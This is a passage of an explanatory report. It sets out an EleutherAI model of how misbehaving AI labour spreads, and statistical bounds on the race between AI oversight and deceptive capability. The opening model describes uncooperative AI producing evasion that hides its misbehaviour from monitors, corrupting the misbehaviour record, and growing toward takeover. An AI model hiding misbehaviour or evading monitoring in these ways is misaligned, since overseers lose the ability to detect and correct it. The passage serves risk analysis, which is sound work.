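F_u = (1 − O_fix) G.

If F is the total production of new labour from all sources, the uncooperative share changes at the rate

q_u′ = γ (F_u / F − q_u).

The share rises whenever uncooperative labour makes up more of new production than of the existing pool. The constant γ, set at 1.75, controls how fast new systems replace old ones. Total production is q_c + q_h + r q_u, minus the intercepted work that developers throw away instead of redirecting to cooperative use. EleutherAI assumes they throw away 70% of intercepted work.

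The starting share of uncooperative labour is 5%, because EleutherAI took an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% from developers' own monitoring and tests and assumed that overseers see half of all misbehaviour. With these values, G is about 0.42. Roughly 0.30 gets past the fixes, out of a total production of 5.9, so 5.1% of new labour is uncooperative. This is almost the same as the starting share, so the share barely changes at first.

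The balance ends as human labour becomes less important. At the start, human leakage accounts for most new uncooperative labour, but humans also produce a lot of cooperative labour that dilutes it. Removing the humans and leaving everything else unchanged raises the uncooperative fraction of new production from 5.1% to 8.0%. Uncooperative labour then reproduces itself within a much smaller total, and its share starts to grow.

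#### Monitoring against evasion

The fixed share O_fix depends on a second contest. The model keeps account of three stocks, each measured per unit of AI labour:

- b is misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed.
- s is misbehaviour that they have fixed.
- e is evasion, which covers everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see.

They change according to

b′ = M/F − ρb − b,

s′ = ρb − s,

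e′ = c₀ + a c_m q_u / F − e.

M is new monitoring work, which people and cooperative AI produce at a rate c_m. Developers fix documented problems at a rate ρ, which moves those problems from b to s. The last term in each equation is there because a fixed amount of monitoring or evasion counts for less as AI labour grows.

Evasion has two sources. The constant c₀ stands for the difficulty that comes with scale, since an automated research organisation is harder to check than an assistant doing small tasks, even if nobody is hiding anything. The other source is deliberate. Uncooperative labour produces evasion a times as effectively as cooperative labour produces monitoring, and EleutherAI sets a at 2. Overseers can see the fraction

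O_obs = (b + s) / (b + s + e),

but only the fixed part holds uncooperative labour back:

O_fix = s / (b + s + e).

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated introduction to the model, compares evasion to a fog. More uncooperative labour thickens the fog, and the fog protects that labour from correction, so it can grow further.

#### The central result

With the central values and no change in policy, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk but acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

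Under the equations, the share would settle at about 16% if O_fix stayed at 0.28, and evasion accounts for the rise above that. By the time the share reaches 25%, overseers see about 34% of misbehaviour instead of 50%, and they have fixed about 19% instead of 28%.

If AI labour doubles every five months, it overtakes human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after that, when AI labour is ten times human labour, and crosses 20% more than five years after AI labour overtakes human labour. Other plausible values usually give faster failures. EleutherAI ran the model many times with seven parameters drawn at random. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median run crossed that line about 1.4 years after AI labour overtook human labour, and a quarter crossed it within five months.

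Faster AI progress takes the model along the same path in less time, because all its rates are relative to the growth of AI labour. This assumes that safety work speeds up along with everything else, which conflicts with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that haste harms safety research. EleutherAI derived ρ from Anthropic's published audits, in which the rate of known misbehaviour halved about every four months. If AI labour began to double twice as fast but fixes still took as long, ρ would be half as large, and the model would end in complete takeover by uncooperative labour.

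#### What reverses the outcome

Any one of four changes would keep the uncooperative share below 10% in the long run.

| What changes | Central value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 0.062 | Below about 0.03 |
| Reproduction rate of uncooperative labour | 1 | Below 0.7 |
| Monitoring, relative to evasion | Evasion has a twofold advantage | About three times more monitoring |
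| Rate at which developers fix known problems | 1.27 | About six times higher |

Developers can pay for more monitoring or faster fixes, but lower leakage and slower reproduction depend mostly on whether EleutherAI's estimates were too pessimistic. Even extremely fast fixes leave the share at about 8%, because developers cannot fix what they have not seen. Small changes in the wrong direction, such as somewhat higher leakage or slower fixes, lead to full takeover.

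In this model, the long-run result does not depend on the starting share, leakage from human labour, or whether people are better than AI at monitoring. If the rates are unfavourable, a good start only delays the bad result.

#### Good and bad paths look alike

Overseers see only the part of the uncooperative share that their monitoring picks up, O_obs × q_u, and have to judge from that which path they are on. This observed share does help predict the outcome. In EleutherAI's random runs, 35% ended with an uncooperative share below 10%. That figure was 60% among runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour caught up with human labour, and 29% among the others. When the same test was applied at the point where AI labour was five times human labour, the gap was wider, at 79% and 22%.

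A record of low observed misbehaviour cannot prove safety. For every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. A company could see a low rate for years while the true share rose and its ability to detect the problem fell at about the same pace. More data of the same kind would not help it tell which path it was on.

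Evidence of misbehaviour is easier to trust than evidence of good behaviour. An observed misbehaviour rate of 20% proves that the true rate is above 10%, and by the time AI labour matched human labour, about a third of the runs were already more than a percentage point away from every good path. Sudden failures also tend to give a warning that gradual declines do not. If a new generation of AI turns uncooperative all at once, observed misbehaviour jumps because the AI has not yet had time to develop new ways of hiding it.

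#### How far to trust it

The 25% figure depends heavily on EleutherAI's decision to treat all of today's misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself in later systems. EleutherAI accepts that very little does so now, but makes this assumption because it expects self-propagation to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the long-run share is about 1.5%, far below the risk line.

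Other simplifications could make the model too optimistic. It holds leakage constant, although more ambitious AI systems may conflict with safety rules more often. It also holds the reproduction rate constant, although uncooperative AI might find a new way to spread and exploit it until developers close it off. When EleutherAI let both rates fluctuate, the share of runs that ended well fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the fluctuations. The model also assumes that fixes never hit cooperative labour by mistake, so it understates the losses from safety measures.

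There is little evidence for the parameters. Estimates of how much misbehaviour overseers now see range from 30% to 90%, and EleutherAI's widest range for the true starting share is about 0.1% to 67%. EleutherAI says it has no strong reason for setting the advantage of evasion at 2. Running newer audits on older models may give better measurements, but those would arrive late.

EleutherAI also answers the objection that deceptive AI would break any such model. It argues that a deceiver can corrupt the record of misbehaviour much more easily than it can change the underlying rates of leakage and reproduction. That may be true, but EleutherAI calculated leakage from that record, so if the record is wrong, the leakage estimate is wrong too.

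The model is least reliable above the 10% line, where uncooperative AI might openly attack the cooperative pool, or alarmed companies might move resources into safety. The equations include neither possibility. They also hold policy fixed, so they leave out the incident route.

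## What can records of past races show, and what can they never show?

There are good causal reasons to think that the oversight time and the capability time depend on each other, but a forecaster can't infer from them how strongly. The natural place to look is records of past races. No race between oversight and deceptive capability has finished yet, so this section considers the best records anyone could hope for. These hypothetical records cover an unlimited number of comparable races and give the date and type of the first arrival in each, but nothing that happens afterwards.

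A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited observable data would determine it. Everything about the first arrival is identifiable from these records, but the dependence between the two latent times and the net probability of either event are not.

### What the records reveal

The cumulative incidences and the first-arrival probability are shares of the recorded races, so counting is enough to find them. With unlimited records, they have no sampling error.

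The cause-specific hazards take one more step. Suppose a million races run with the invented hazards of 0.1 a year for oversight and 0.2 for deceptive capability. After two years, about 548,800 of them have had no arrival. Over the next month, oversight arrives first in about 4,520 of those. Dividing the second number by the first and multiplying by twelve gives 0.099 a year, and shorter intervals bring the answer closer to 0.1. In symbols, if f₁(t) is the slope of the cumulative incidence of oversight and S(t) is the share of races with no arrival by time t, the cause-specific hazard is

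λ₁(t) = f₁(t) / S(t).

This calculation works whether or not the two latent times are independent. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025) explains that a cause-specific hazard depends only on what happens next in cases where neither event has happened yet, and analysts can see which cases those are. They can treat a race in which deceptive capability arrives first as if observation stopped on that date and still get the right hazard for oversight. But Beyersmann and colleagues warn that the result does not describe a world without the competing event.

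A medical example shows the limits of such records. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, in *Competing risks as a multi-state model* (2002), followed 5,983 Danish patients who left hospital alive after a heart attack. Over two to four years, 1,261 died of cardiovascular disease and 398 of other causes. The data show that being ten years older roughly doubles the hazard of non-cardiovascular death and raises the hazard of sudden cardiovascular death by 56%. But they can't show when cardiovascular disease would have killed the 398 patients who died of other causes.

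Cause-specific hazards, cumulative incidences and the first-arrival probability all describe a world in which every risk operates. Statisticians call such quantities *crude*, as opposed to *net*.

### The Cox–Tsiatis theorem

David Cox pointed out in 1959 that records of two competing risks are not enough to determine how the risks are related. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved the result for any number of risks. According to *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013), the joint distribution of the latent times is not identifiable even when both marginal distributions are known. Crowder called this the field's "identifiability crisis".

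For two events, the theorem is as follows: *for any dependent pair of latent times, there is an independent pair that produces exactly the same records.*

To prove it, let X be the time when oversight arrives and Y the time when deceptive capability arrives, and let H(s, t) be the probability that X is later than s and Y is later than t. The proof assumes that H is smooth and that X and Y are never equal.

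**Step 1: work out the records that the dependent pair produces.** The probability that neither event has happened by time t is S(t) = H(t, t). Now take a short interval from t to t + h. The probability that oversight arrives first, and does so in this interval, is at least

H(t, t + h) − H(t + h, t + h),

which counts only the races where deceptive capability holds off until the interval is over. It is at most

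H(t, t) − H(t + h, t),

which also counts races where deceptive capability arrives within the interval but before oversight. After division by h, both expressions approach the same limit as h shrinks to zero. The density of "oversight first at time t" must therefore equal that limit:

f₁(t) = −∂₁H(t, t),

where ∂₁ means the slope of H in its first argument. In the same way, the density of "capability first at time t" is f₂(t) = −∂₂H(t, t).

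**Step 2: convert the densities into hazards.** The cause-specific hazards are λ₁ = f₁ / S and λ₂ = f₂ / S. Since S(t) = H(t, t), its slope is ∂₁H + ∂₂H, or −(f₁ + f₂). So λ₁ + λ₂ = −S′ / S, and integrating gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ (λ₁ + λ₂) du).

**Step 3: build the independent pair.** Let X\* and Y\* be independent times with

P(X\* > t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ₁ du) and P(Y\* > t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ₂ du).

**Step 4.** Because X\* and Y\* are independent, the probability that neither has happened by t is the product of these two expressions, which is S(t). Multiplying S(t) by λ₁(t) gives the density of oversight arriving first at t, which is f₁(t). The same argument gives f₂(t) for capability. The two pairs therefore produce first arrivals of each type at the same rate on every date, which completes the proof.

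Only one pair of independent times can match the records. If the times are independent, the hazard of each event on its own equals its cause-specific hazard, so the records determine both marginal distributions. Lindqvist (2006) notes in *Competing Risks* that an independent time constructed this way may have an "atom at infinity", a positive probability that the event never happens.

Researchers use the theorem to simulate data. *Understanding competing risks* notes that the usual method is to draw two independent latent times whose hazards equal the cause-specific hazards. The simulated records have the right distribution even if the real latent times are strongly dependent.

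### How far wrong an analyst can go

In the invented example, the marginal survival functions are e^(−0.1s) for oversight and e^(−0.2t) for deceptive capability. If these stay fixed, the net probability that oversight arrives within ten years is 0.63 however the two times are related, because it depends only on the distribution of the oversight time.

Now let the times depend on each other. Tsiatis's own illustration, about two unspecified diseases, has the same two rates and an interaction term:

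H(s, t) = exp(−0.1s − 0.2t − 0.02st).

Setting t to zero still gives e^(−0.1s), so the marginal distribution of the oversight time has not changed. The interaction term makes it less likely that both times are late or that both are early. The probability that both events happen within a year is 0.003, compared with 0.017 under independence. Late oversight thus tends to go with early deceptive capability, as it would if racing between companies delayed oversight and sped up deceptive capability.

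By Step 1 and Step 2, the cause-specific hazard of oversight is 0.1 + 0.02t. It rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.3 after ten years, because a race that is still open after ten years is one where deceptive capability is late, and in those races oversight tends to be early. An analyst who assumes independence takes the rising hazard to be the hazard that oversight would have on its own. The probability that oversight is later than t then comes out as

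exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²).

At ten years this is e^(−2), or 0.14, so the analyst puts the net probability of oversight at 0.86 instead of 0.63. The crude figures in the next table are the same for the dependent pair and the independent pair the analyst assumes.

| Time from now | Oversight first | Capability first | Neither yet | True net probability of oversight | Net probability if the analyst assumes independence |
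|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 years | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 10 years | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

At these rates, the interaction θ cannot exceed 0.02, because the probability that both events happen within a very short time h of the start is about (0.1 × 0.2 − θ)h², which would be negative for any larger θ. Tsiatis also plotted curves for an interaction of 0.1. No such distribution exists, since it would give a probability of −0.05 that both events happen in the first year, but this error does not affect the theorem.

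The error can also go the other way. A *copula* is the function that joins two marginal distributions into a joint one and so carries their dependence. The Clayton copula makes early oversight go with early deceptive capability. It arises, for example, if every race has its own hidden pace that multiplies both hazards and varies between races according to a gamma distribution, a connection that SAS's *The COPULA Procedure (Experimental)* uses to simulate from it. *Kendall's tau* measures the strength of the dependence. Take two races at random. Tau is the probability that the race with the earlier oversight time also has the earlier capability time, minus the probability that it has the later one. A tau of 0.5 means that the two orders agree three times out of four. With the marginal distributions of the invented example, the joint survival function is then

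H(s, t) = (e^(0.2s) + e^(0.4t) − 1)^(−1/2),

and the cause-specific hazard of oversight is

λ₁(t) = 0.1e^(0.2t) / (e^(0.2t) + e^(0.4t) − 1).

This hazard falls from 0.1 at the start to 0.012 after ten years. Fast races finish early, so the races still undecided are mostly slow ones, in which oversight also arrives late. The analyst mistakes this change in the mix of races for a decline in oversight research and estimates the ten-year net probability at 0.31.

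| True relationship between the two times | Oversight first within 10 years | Oversight first at any date | True net probability of oversight at 10 years | Net probability if the analyst assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Tsiatis's example, tau −0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Clayton copula, tau 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

In the Clayton case, the analyst's error grows over longer periods. The estimated total hazard of oversight over all future years is only 0.43, so the analyst calculates a probability of e^(−0.43), or 0.65, that oversight would never arrive even if people held deceptive capability back forever. This probability is Lindqvist's atom at infinity. Its true value is zero, because oversight would be certain to arrive eventually. The analyst would conclude that a delay was mostly useless, when a ten-year delay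 would give oversight a 63% chance of arriving.

In all three cases, the analyst's crude figures are exactly right, but the assumed copula is wrong. Zheng and Klein proved in 1995 that if the copula is known, the records identify both marginal distributions. Independence is just one copula an analyst might choose. Without an assumption about the copula, the records only put bounds on the net probability.

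### Why a good fit does not confirm independence

Tsiatis's theorem shows that for any set of records, even one produced by strongly dependent times, some model with independent times fits perfectly. The usual check on an assumption, whether a model built on it fits the data, therefore cannot test independence. Tsiatis noticed that studies of competing risks often assumed independence for convenience, then reported with satisfaction that the calculated crude probabilities matched the observed ones.

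A poor fit is not much more informative than a good one. Suppose an analyst fits a model with independent times and constant hazards to records from Tsiatis's example. The model fits badly because the hazards in the records rise. The analyst can then get a perfect fit either by keeping independence and letting the hazards rise, or by keeping the constant marginal hazards and adding the interaction.

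Estimating the dependence as a parameter doesn't help either. In this example, unlimited records would determine the three numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.02 exactly, but 0.02 is the strength of the interaction between the two times in the dependent model and the amount by which each hazard rises every year in the independent one. Volf's *On competing risks and problem of identification* makes the general point that an analyst can have a consistent estimate of the parameters and still not know which model they belong to. So when software reports a precise, statistically significant dependence parameter from first-arrival records, that parameter represents dependence only because the chosen model defines it that way.

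An assumption *identifies* a model if it leaves only one set of latent times for each possible set of records. It is *refutable* if some possible records would contradict it. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) points out that an assumption can identify a model without being refutable. Independence is such an assumption, so it always yields a definite net probability, whether or not it is true.

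### What a Bayesian can learn

A Bayesian forecaster can put a probability on each possible form of dependence and update it as records come in, but records can't distinguish between forms that imply the same hazards. Suppose the records show the hazards of Tsiatis's example, 0.1 + 0.02t for oversight and 0.2 + 0.02t for deceptive capability. The forecaster considers two explanations, the dependent pair with a net probability of 0.63 and the independent pair with 0.86. Every record is equally probable under both, so no record changes the odds between them. If the forecaster starts out thinking the two equally likely given these hazards, they are still equally likely after a million races, and the estimate of the net probability stays at their average, about 0.75.

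Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives the general rule. A model's unknowns can be divided into a part that determines the distribution of the data and a part that has no further effect on it. No dataset changes the forecaster's beliefs about the second part for any given value of the first. In the race, the first part consists of the cause-specific hazards and the second is the dependence. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, cites Dennis Lindley's view that prior distributions make it possible to analyse models of this kind, and adds that "there is no Bayesian free lunch", because the analyst learns nothing about some of the parameters from the data.

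The words "given the first" are needed because overall beliefs about the dependence can still shift. A forecaster who expects independent times to have constant hazards will take rising hazards as evidence of dependence. The shift comes from that expectation, so a colleague without it would see no such evidence.

Gustafson shows how convincing this effect can look, using an HIV survey of 787 people in which 36 test results were missing. To estimate how common HIV is, an analyst might assume that people with missing results are infected as often as everyone else. The survey data cannot test this assumption, because the 36 results are unknown. Yet when Gustafson compared models with and without the assumption, using priors that looked neutral for both, the data favoured the assumption by a factor of 3.73 and raised its probability from 50% to 79%. That factor came from the number of missing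 results, not from any information about whether those 36 people were infected. The two priors led to different predictions of that number, and the model without the assumption made a share as small as 5% unlikely.

Neath and Samaniego (1996), in *On bayesian estimation of the multiple decrement function*, found that in competing risks a forecaster's estimate may be worse after seeing the data than before, even with unlimited data. In Tsiatis's example, a forecaster who happens to guess the correct net probability, 0.63, but is sure that the times are independent will move to 0.86 as the records accumulate.

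Prior knowledge about the dependence is still useful. In the HIV example, Gustafson calculated how giving the untestable assumption a 50% chance of being true would affect the typical error with unlimited data. Compared with leaving the assumption out, this reduced the error by 16% if the assumption held half the time and increased it by 12% if it never held. A forecaster's causal reasoning about AI can improve the estimate in the same way if the reasoning is good.

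### Do latent times mean anything?

The lack of identifiability is one reason for the advice to work with hazards instead of latent times. Prentice, Kalbfleisch and Peterson, with three co-authors, objected in 1978 that latent times also lack a physical interpretation and bring in unwarranted assumptions. They argued that it makes no sense to ask how often one type of failure would occur if another were removed, unless one specifies how it would be removed. Per Kragh Andersen and Niels Keiding made a later version of this objection in *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multi-state models* (2010), where "Stick to this world" is one of their three principles for such analyses.

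The objection applies with some force to AI. Suppose adequate oversight tools arrive in 2031, before any AI system can deceive its overseers. The latent capability time is the date at which a system would first have deceived its overseers if those tools had not arrived. That date depends on the overseers the system faces, so it has no definite meaning until someone specifies what tools they would have had instead.

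Holding back deceptive capability is just as ambiguous. A government might stop companies from training stronger models, which would leave interpretability researchers with only older models to study. It might instead allow the training but restrict the use of the resulting models, so that researchers could still study the newest ones. If the policy had no effect on oversight research, the hazard of oversight would stay at 0.1, and oversight would arrive within ten years with probability 0.63. If the first policy halved the hazard to 0.05, the probability would fall to 0.39. If the second freed enough researchers to double the hazard to 0.2, the probability would rise to 0.86.

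The main reply is that some decisions depend on the net quantity. Lindqvist, who works on the reliability of machines, gives the example of a component that a maintenance crew may replace before it fails. The records show only which event came first and when. A manager considering cutting back maintenance needs to know how soon components would fail without it. Assuming that failure and replacement times are independent implies that stopping maintenance would not raise the failure rate among components still in use. That is absurd, because crews replace the components that show signs of wear. Lindqvist therefore thinks it often makes sense to use engineering knowledge to model what the records cannot show.

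Someone deciding whether to delay AI capability is in the manager's position. In the invented example, the cumulative incidence of oversight after ten years is 0.32, but that figure assumes deceptive capability can arrive at any time. The case for a delay depends on how likely oversight is to arrive while capability is delayed.

Crude quantities can also mislead someone who is choosing between policies. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical prostate cancer treatment that immediately kills every patient through heart disease. The treatment looks like a success if judged by the cumulative incidence of prostate cancer death, which falls to zero. Young and colleagues recommend also reporting the effect on the competing event, here death from heart disease, which would expose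 the problem. In the AI race, a policy could likewise lower the cumulative incidence of oversight without slowing oversight research, by making deceptive capability arrive sooner.

For Young and colleagues, whether a net quantity is well defined depends on whether an intervention that eliminates the competing event can be described clearly enough. An intervention that delays AI capability is easier to imagine than one that eliminates death, so the objection that net quantities are meaningless is weaker here than in medicine. Prentice and colleagues themselves allowed that once the mechanism is specified, analysts can sometimes extrapolate sensibly from existing data.

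A well-specified intervention may still be untried in the cases that matter. Young and colleagues discuss infections that patients catch in hospital, where going home is the competing event. Doctors could keep some patients in longer, but they almost never keep those who have fully recovered, so hospital records provide little evidence of how often such patients would become infected if they stayed. If companies had only paused work on their weaker AI systems, records of those pauses would likewise provide little evidence of what would happen if they paused work on their strongest ones.

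## How wide are the bounds when the dependence is unknown?

Records of first arrivals cannot determine the net probability of oversight, but they rule out some values. In 1976 the statistician Arthur Peterson derived the range of values that remain possible when an analyst assumes nothing about how the two arrival times are related.

### Peterson's bounds

In a million races with the same invented hazards and independent arrival times, oversight comes first within ten years in about 317,000 and deceptive capability in about 633,000. Neither arrives in that time in the other 50,000.

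The 317,000 certainly count towards the net probability of oversight within ten years, and the 50,000 don't. In the remaining 633,000, deceptive capability came first, and the records don't show when oversight would have followed. It might have arrived by year ten in all of them or in none, so the net probability is between 0.32 and 0.95.

In symbols, let X be the oversight time and Y the capability time. Then

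P(X ≤ t) = P(X ≤ t and X < Y) + P(X ≤ t and Y < X).

The first term on the right is the cumulative incidence of oversight, which the records reveal. The second is hidden. It cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed the cumulative incidence of deceptive capability, because if Y < X ≤ t then deceptive capability came first and did so by t. The two cumulative incidences add up to the probability that either event has happened, so

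cumulative incidence of oversight ≤ net probability of oversight ≤ probability that either event has happened.

| Time from now | Lower bound | True net probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 5 years | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Each end of the range corresponds to an extreme form of dependence. The ten-year figure would be 0.32 if oversight always took more than ten years to arrive in races where deceptive capability came first within ten. It would be 0.95 if oversight always arrived before the ten years were up in those races. Under independence, the true figure lies between the two, because oversight arrives within ten years in about half of the 633,000 races where deceptive capability came first.

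More records do not bring the two ends together. With a thousand races, sampling error blurs the lower bound by about 0.03 in either direction, and with a million by about 0.001. But the distance between the bounds is the cumulative incidence of deceptive capability, 0.63 after ten years, and that is a fact about the races and not an error in measuring them. It can only grow as the period gets longer. The bounds are tight only when the competing event is rare, which is why the net probability of deceptive capability has a narrower ten-year range, from 0.63 to 0.95. (Forecasters who start from two separate timeline forecasts instead of records need different bounds.)

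### Curves that fit between the bounds but cannot occur

Peterson's bounds apply to one date at a time. A forecaster who draws a curve of net probabilities for every date faces more constraints than the table shows. Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, worked out exactly which curves are possible.

The gap between the net probability of oversight and its cumulative incidence can never shrink over time. Martin Crowder found this condition first, and Bedford and Meilijson showed that it is almost sufficient. Oversight came first between years five and seven in 3.4% of the recorded races, so the net probability must rise by at least that much over those two years. If it is 0.45 after five years, it must be 0.48 or more after seven. It cannot stay at 0.45, even though that value lies well inside Peterson's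 bounds at both times.

The remaining condition is that a curve may touch the upper bound but not follow it. If the net probability equalled the upper bound on every date, oversight would have to arrive no later than deceptive capability even in the races it lost, which is impossible because losing means arriving later. Bedford and Meilijson also proved that, once the records are fixed, any possible curve for oversight can go with any possible curve for deceptive capability.

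These conditions become useful when a forecaster assumes something about the shape of the curve. Bedford and Meilijson showed that if an event's own hazard is constant, the values that fit the records form an interval, which may be empty. In the running example, the interval for oversight extends from 0.1 up to, but not including, 0.3. A constant hazard of 0.05 is therefore ruled out, whatever the dependence. Assuming a constant hazard also raises the lower bound on the ten-year net probability from 0.32 to 0.63, although the records don't show what would have happened after deceptive capability arrived. For a limited number of records, Bedford and Meilijson provide a conservative statistical test that rejects a proposed curve only when the data clearly conflict with it.

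### Limiting the hazard ratio

Causal reasoning about AI is more likely to give a forecaster a view on the strength of the dependence than on the shape of a curve. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, showed how to use such a view. They define a ratio ρ that compares two hazards of oversight at the same date, both in a world where deceptive capability cannot get in the way:

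ρ = hazard of oversight if the capability time has passed / hazard of oversight if it has not.

If ρ is 1 at every date, the usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives the right answer. A value above 1 means positive dependence, which shared computing power might produce, and a value below 1 means negative dependence, which racing might produce.

Let S be the probability that neither event has happened and N the net probability that oversight has not arrived. Then N − S is the share of races in which only the capability time has passed. If λ₁ is the cause-specific hazard of oversight, the net probability changes at the rate

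N′ = −λ₁ × (S + ρ(N − S)).

The records supply λ₁ and S, and the forecaster supplies ρ. With the invented hazards and a constant ρ other than 3, the solution is

N(t) = (2e^(−0.1ρt) + (1 − ρ)e^(−0.3t)) / (3 − ρ).

| Assumed ρ | Net probability of oversight at 5 years | Net probability of oversight at 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Peterson's lower bound) | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
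| 2 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Infinite (Peterson's upper bound) | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The net probability rises with ρ, so bounds on ρ give bounds on the net probability, even if ρ varies over time within its bounds. A forecaster who is confident that ρ lies between 1/2 and 2 can put the ten-year net probability between 0.50 and 0.78, a range less than half as wide as Peterson's.

Slud and Rubinstein applied this to data on 167 men in a prostate cancer study, of whom 113 had died of a heart attack and 54 of a stroke or a blocked artery in the lung. They estimated the probability of not dying from a heart attack if the other two causes were absent. At 51 months, Peterson's bounds were 0.17 and 0.43. Restricting ρ to between 1/2 and 2 narrowed them to 0.26 and 0.36, and assuming independence gave 0.31.

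They found that the independence calculation is often close to the truth, but goes badly wrong when the competing event is common and strongly related to the event of interest. In one of their artificial populations, five equal groups had different death rates, and a competing event removed about two-thirds of the people before they died. When the true net probability of survival was 0.20, the independence calculation gave 0.31 if the groups with the highest death rates also had the highest rates of removal, and 0.09 if they had the lowest. In the running example, deceptive capability likewise comes first in two-thirds of races, so we can't assume the independence calculation is close to the truth there.

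### Assuming a copula

Assuming a particular copula removes the range altogether. Zheng and Klein (1996), in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks*, constructed a method for recovering the marginal distributions in that case, called the *copula-graphic estimator*. When no two arrivals fall on the same date, it works as follows:

1. Start with both net survival probabilities, one for oversight and one for deceptive capability, at 1.
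2. Go to the date of the next first arrival and count the share of races that are still open after it.
3. If oversight arrived, leave the figure for deceptive capability alone and lower the figure for oversight until the copula, applied to both figures, gives the share still open. If deceptive capability arrived, lower its figure instead.
4. Repeat until the records run out.

Suppose there are only four races. In one, deceptive capability comes first after a year, and in another, oversight comes first after two. The analyst assumes a Clayton copula with a Kendall's tau of 0.5, so that the joint probability is (u⁻² + v⁻² − 1)^(−1/2), where u is the net survival probability for oversight and v the one for deceptive capability. After the first arrival, three-quarters of the races are open, u is still 1, and v drops to 0.75. After the second, half are open. Holding v at 0.75, the analyst solves

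(u⁻² + 0.75⁻² − 1)^(−1/2) = 0.5

and gets u = 0.56. The estimated net probability of oversight within two years is therefore 0.44. Under independence the copula simply multiplies u by v, so u would be 0.67 and the net probability 0.33. The Clayton copula gives a higher figure because it treats the race that deceptive capability won after a year as one where oversight was probably close behind.

For copulas in the Archimedean family, which includes Clayton's, analysts can use direct formulas instead of solving an equation at each step. *Properties of the marginal survival functions for dependent censored data* derives such formulas for both latent times, along with an estimator that performed about as well as the copula-graphic one in simulations. With unlimited records from the running example, the Clayton copula gives a net survival probability for oversight of

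((2 + e^(0.3θt)) / 3)^(−1/θ), where θ = 2τ / (1 − τ)

and τ is Kendall's tau. Since the records cannot reveal tau, the sensible procedure is to calculate the answer for several values. The following table does this for one fixed set of records.

| Assumed Kendall's tau | How often two races have their oversight and capability times in the same order | Net probability at 5 years | Net probability at 10 years |
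|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Never | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 1 | Always | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The extreme rows reproduce Peterson's bounds. John Klein and Melvin Moeschberger proposed in 1988 that analysts state a range for the *concordance*, the tendency of the two times to fall in the same order, and report the resulting range of net probabilities. If a forecaster thinks tau lies between 0 and 0.5, the ten-year net probability lies between 0.63 and 0.91. If the forecaster thinks the dependence is weak but doesn't know whether it is positive or negative, a range for tau from −0.25 to 0.25 gives a net probability between 0.48 and 0.82.

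A range for tau does not determine the shape of the dependence. Under the Clayton copula, the two times are most strongly dependent when both are late, while under the Gumbel copula, another common choice, they are most strongly dependent when both are early. With tau at 0.5 and the same records, the ten-year net probability is 0.91 under the Clayton copula and 0.82 under the Gumbel. An analyst who varies tau within only one copula family will therefore understate the uncertainty.

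The assumed copula can imply things that the forecaster finds hard to believe. With tau at −0.5, the Clayton calculation implies that in 54% of races adequate oversight would never arrive, however long people held deceptive capability back. A forecaster who is sure that oversight will eventually arrive has to reject that row, or at least the combination of that tau with a Clayton copula. The reason for rejecting it comes from the forecaster's other beliefs, because the records fit every row perfectly. Some covariates can help identify the copula, but only with further assumptions about how they work.

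### The war on cancer

President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971. In 2000, the age-adjusted cancer death rate was about 199 per 100,000 Americans a year, almost the same as in 1973, and many observers called the war a failure. Deaths from cardiovascular disease had meanwhile fallen sharply. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, asked whether this decline had hidden progress against cancer. Smoking and obesity contribute to both diseases, so people saved from a heart attack may be unusually likely to get cancer.

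They combined death certificates with census counts for 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, and analysed white men, white women, black men and black women separately. They followed deaths between the ages of 45 and 80. Sampling error was tiny because there were about 40 million observations for white men alone in each of 1970 and 2000.

Honoré and Lleras-Muney first tried Peterson's bounds. If 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease by 60 and 10% have died of cancer, then between 75% and 90% would have survived to 60 if cancer were the only risk. Bounds this wide overlapped so much for 1970 and 2000 that the researchers couldn't tell whether cancer survival had risen or fallen.

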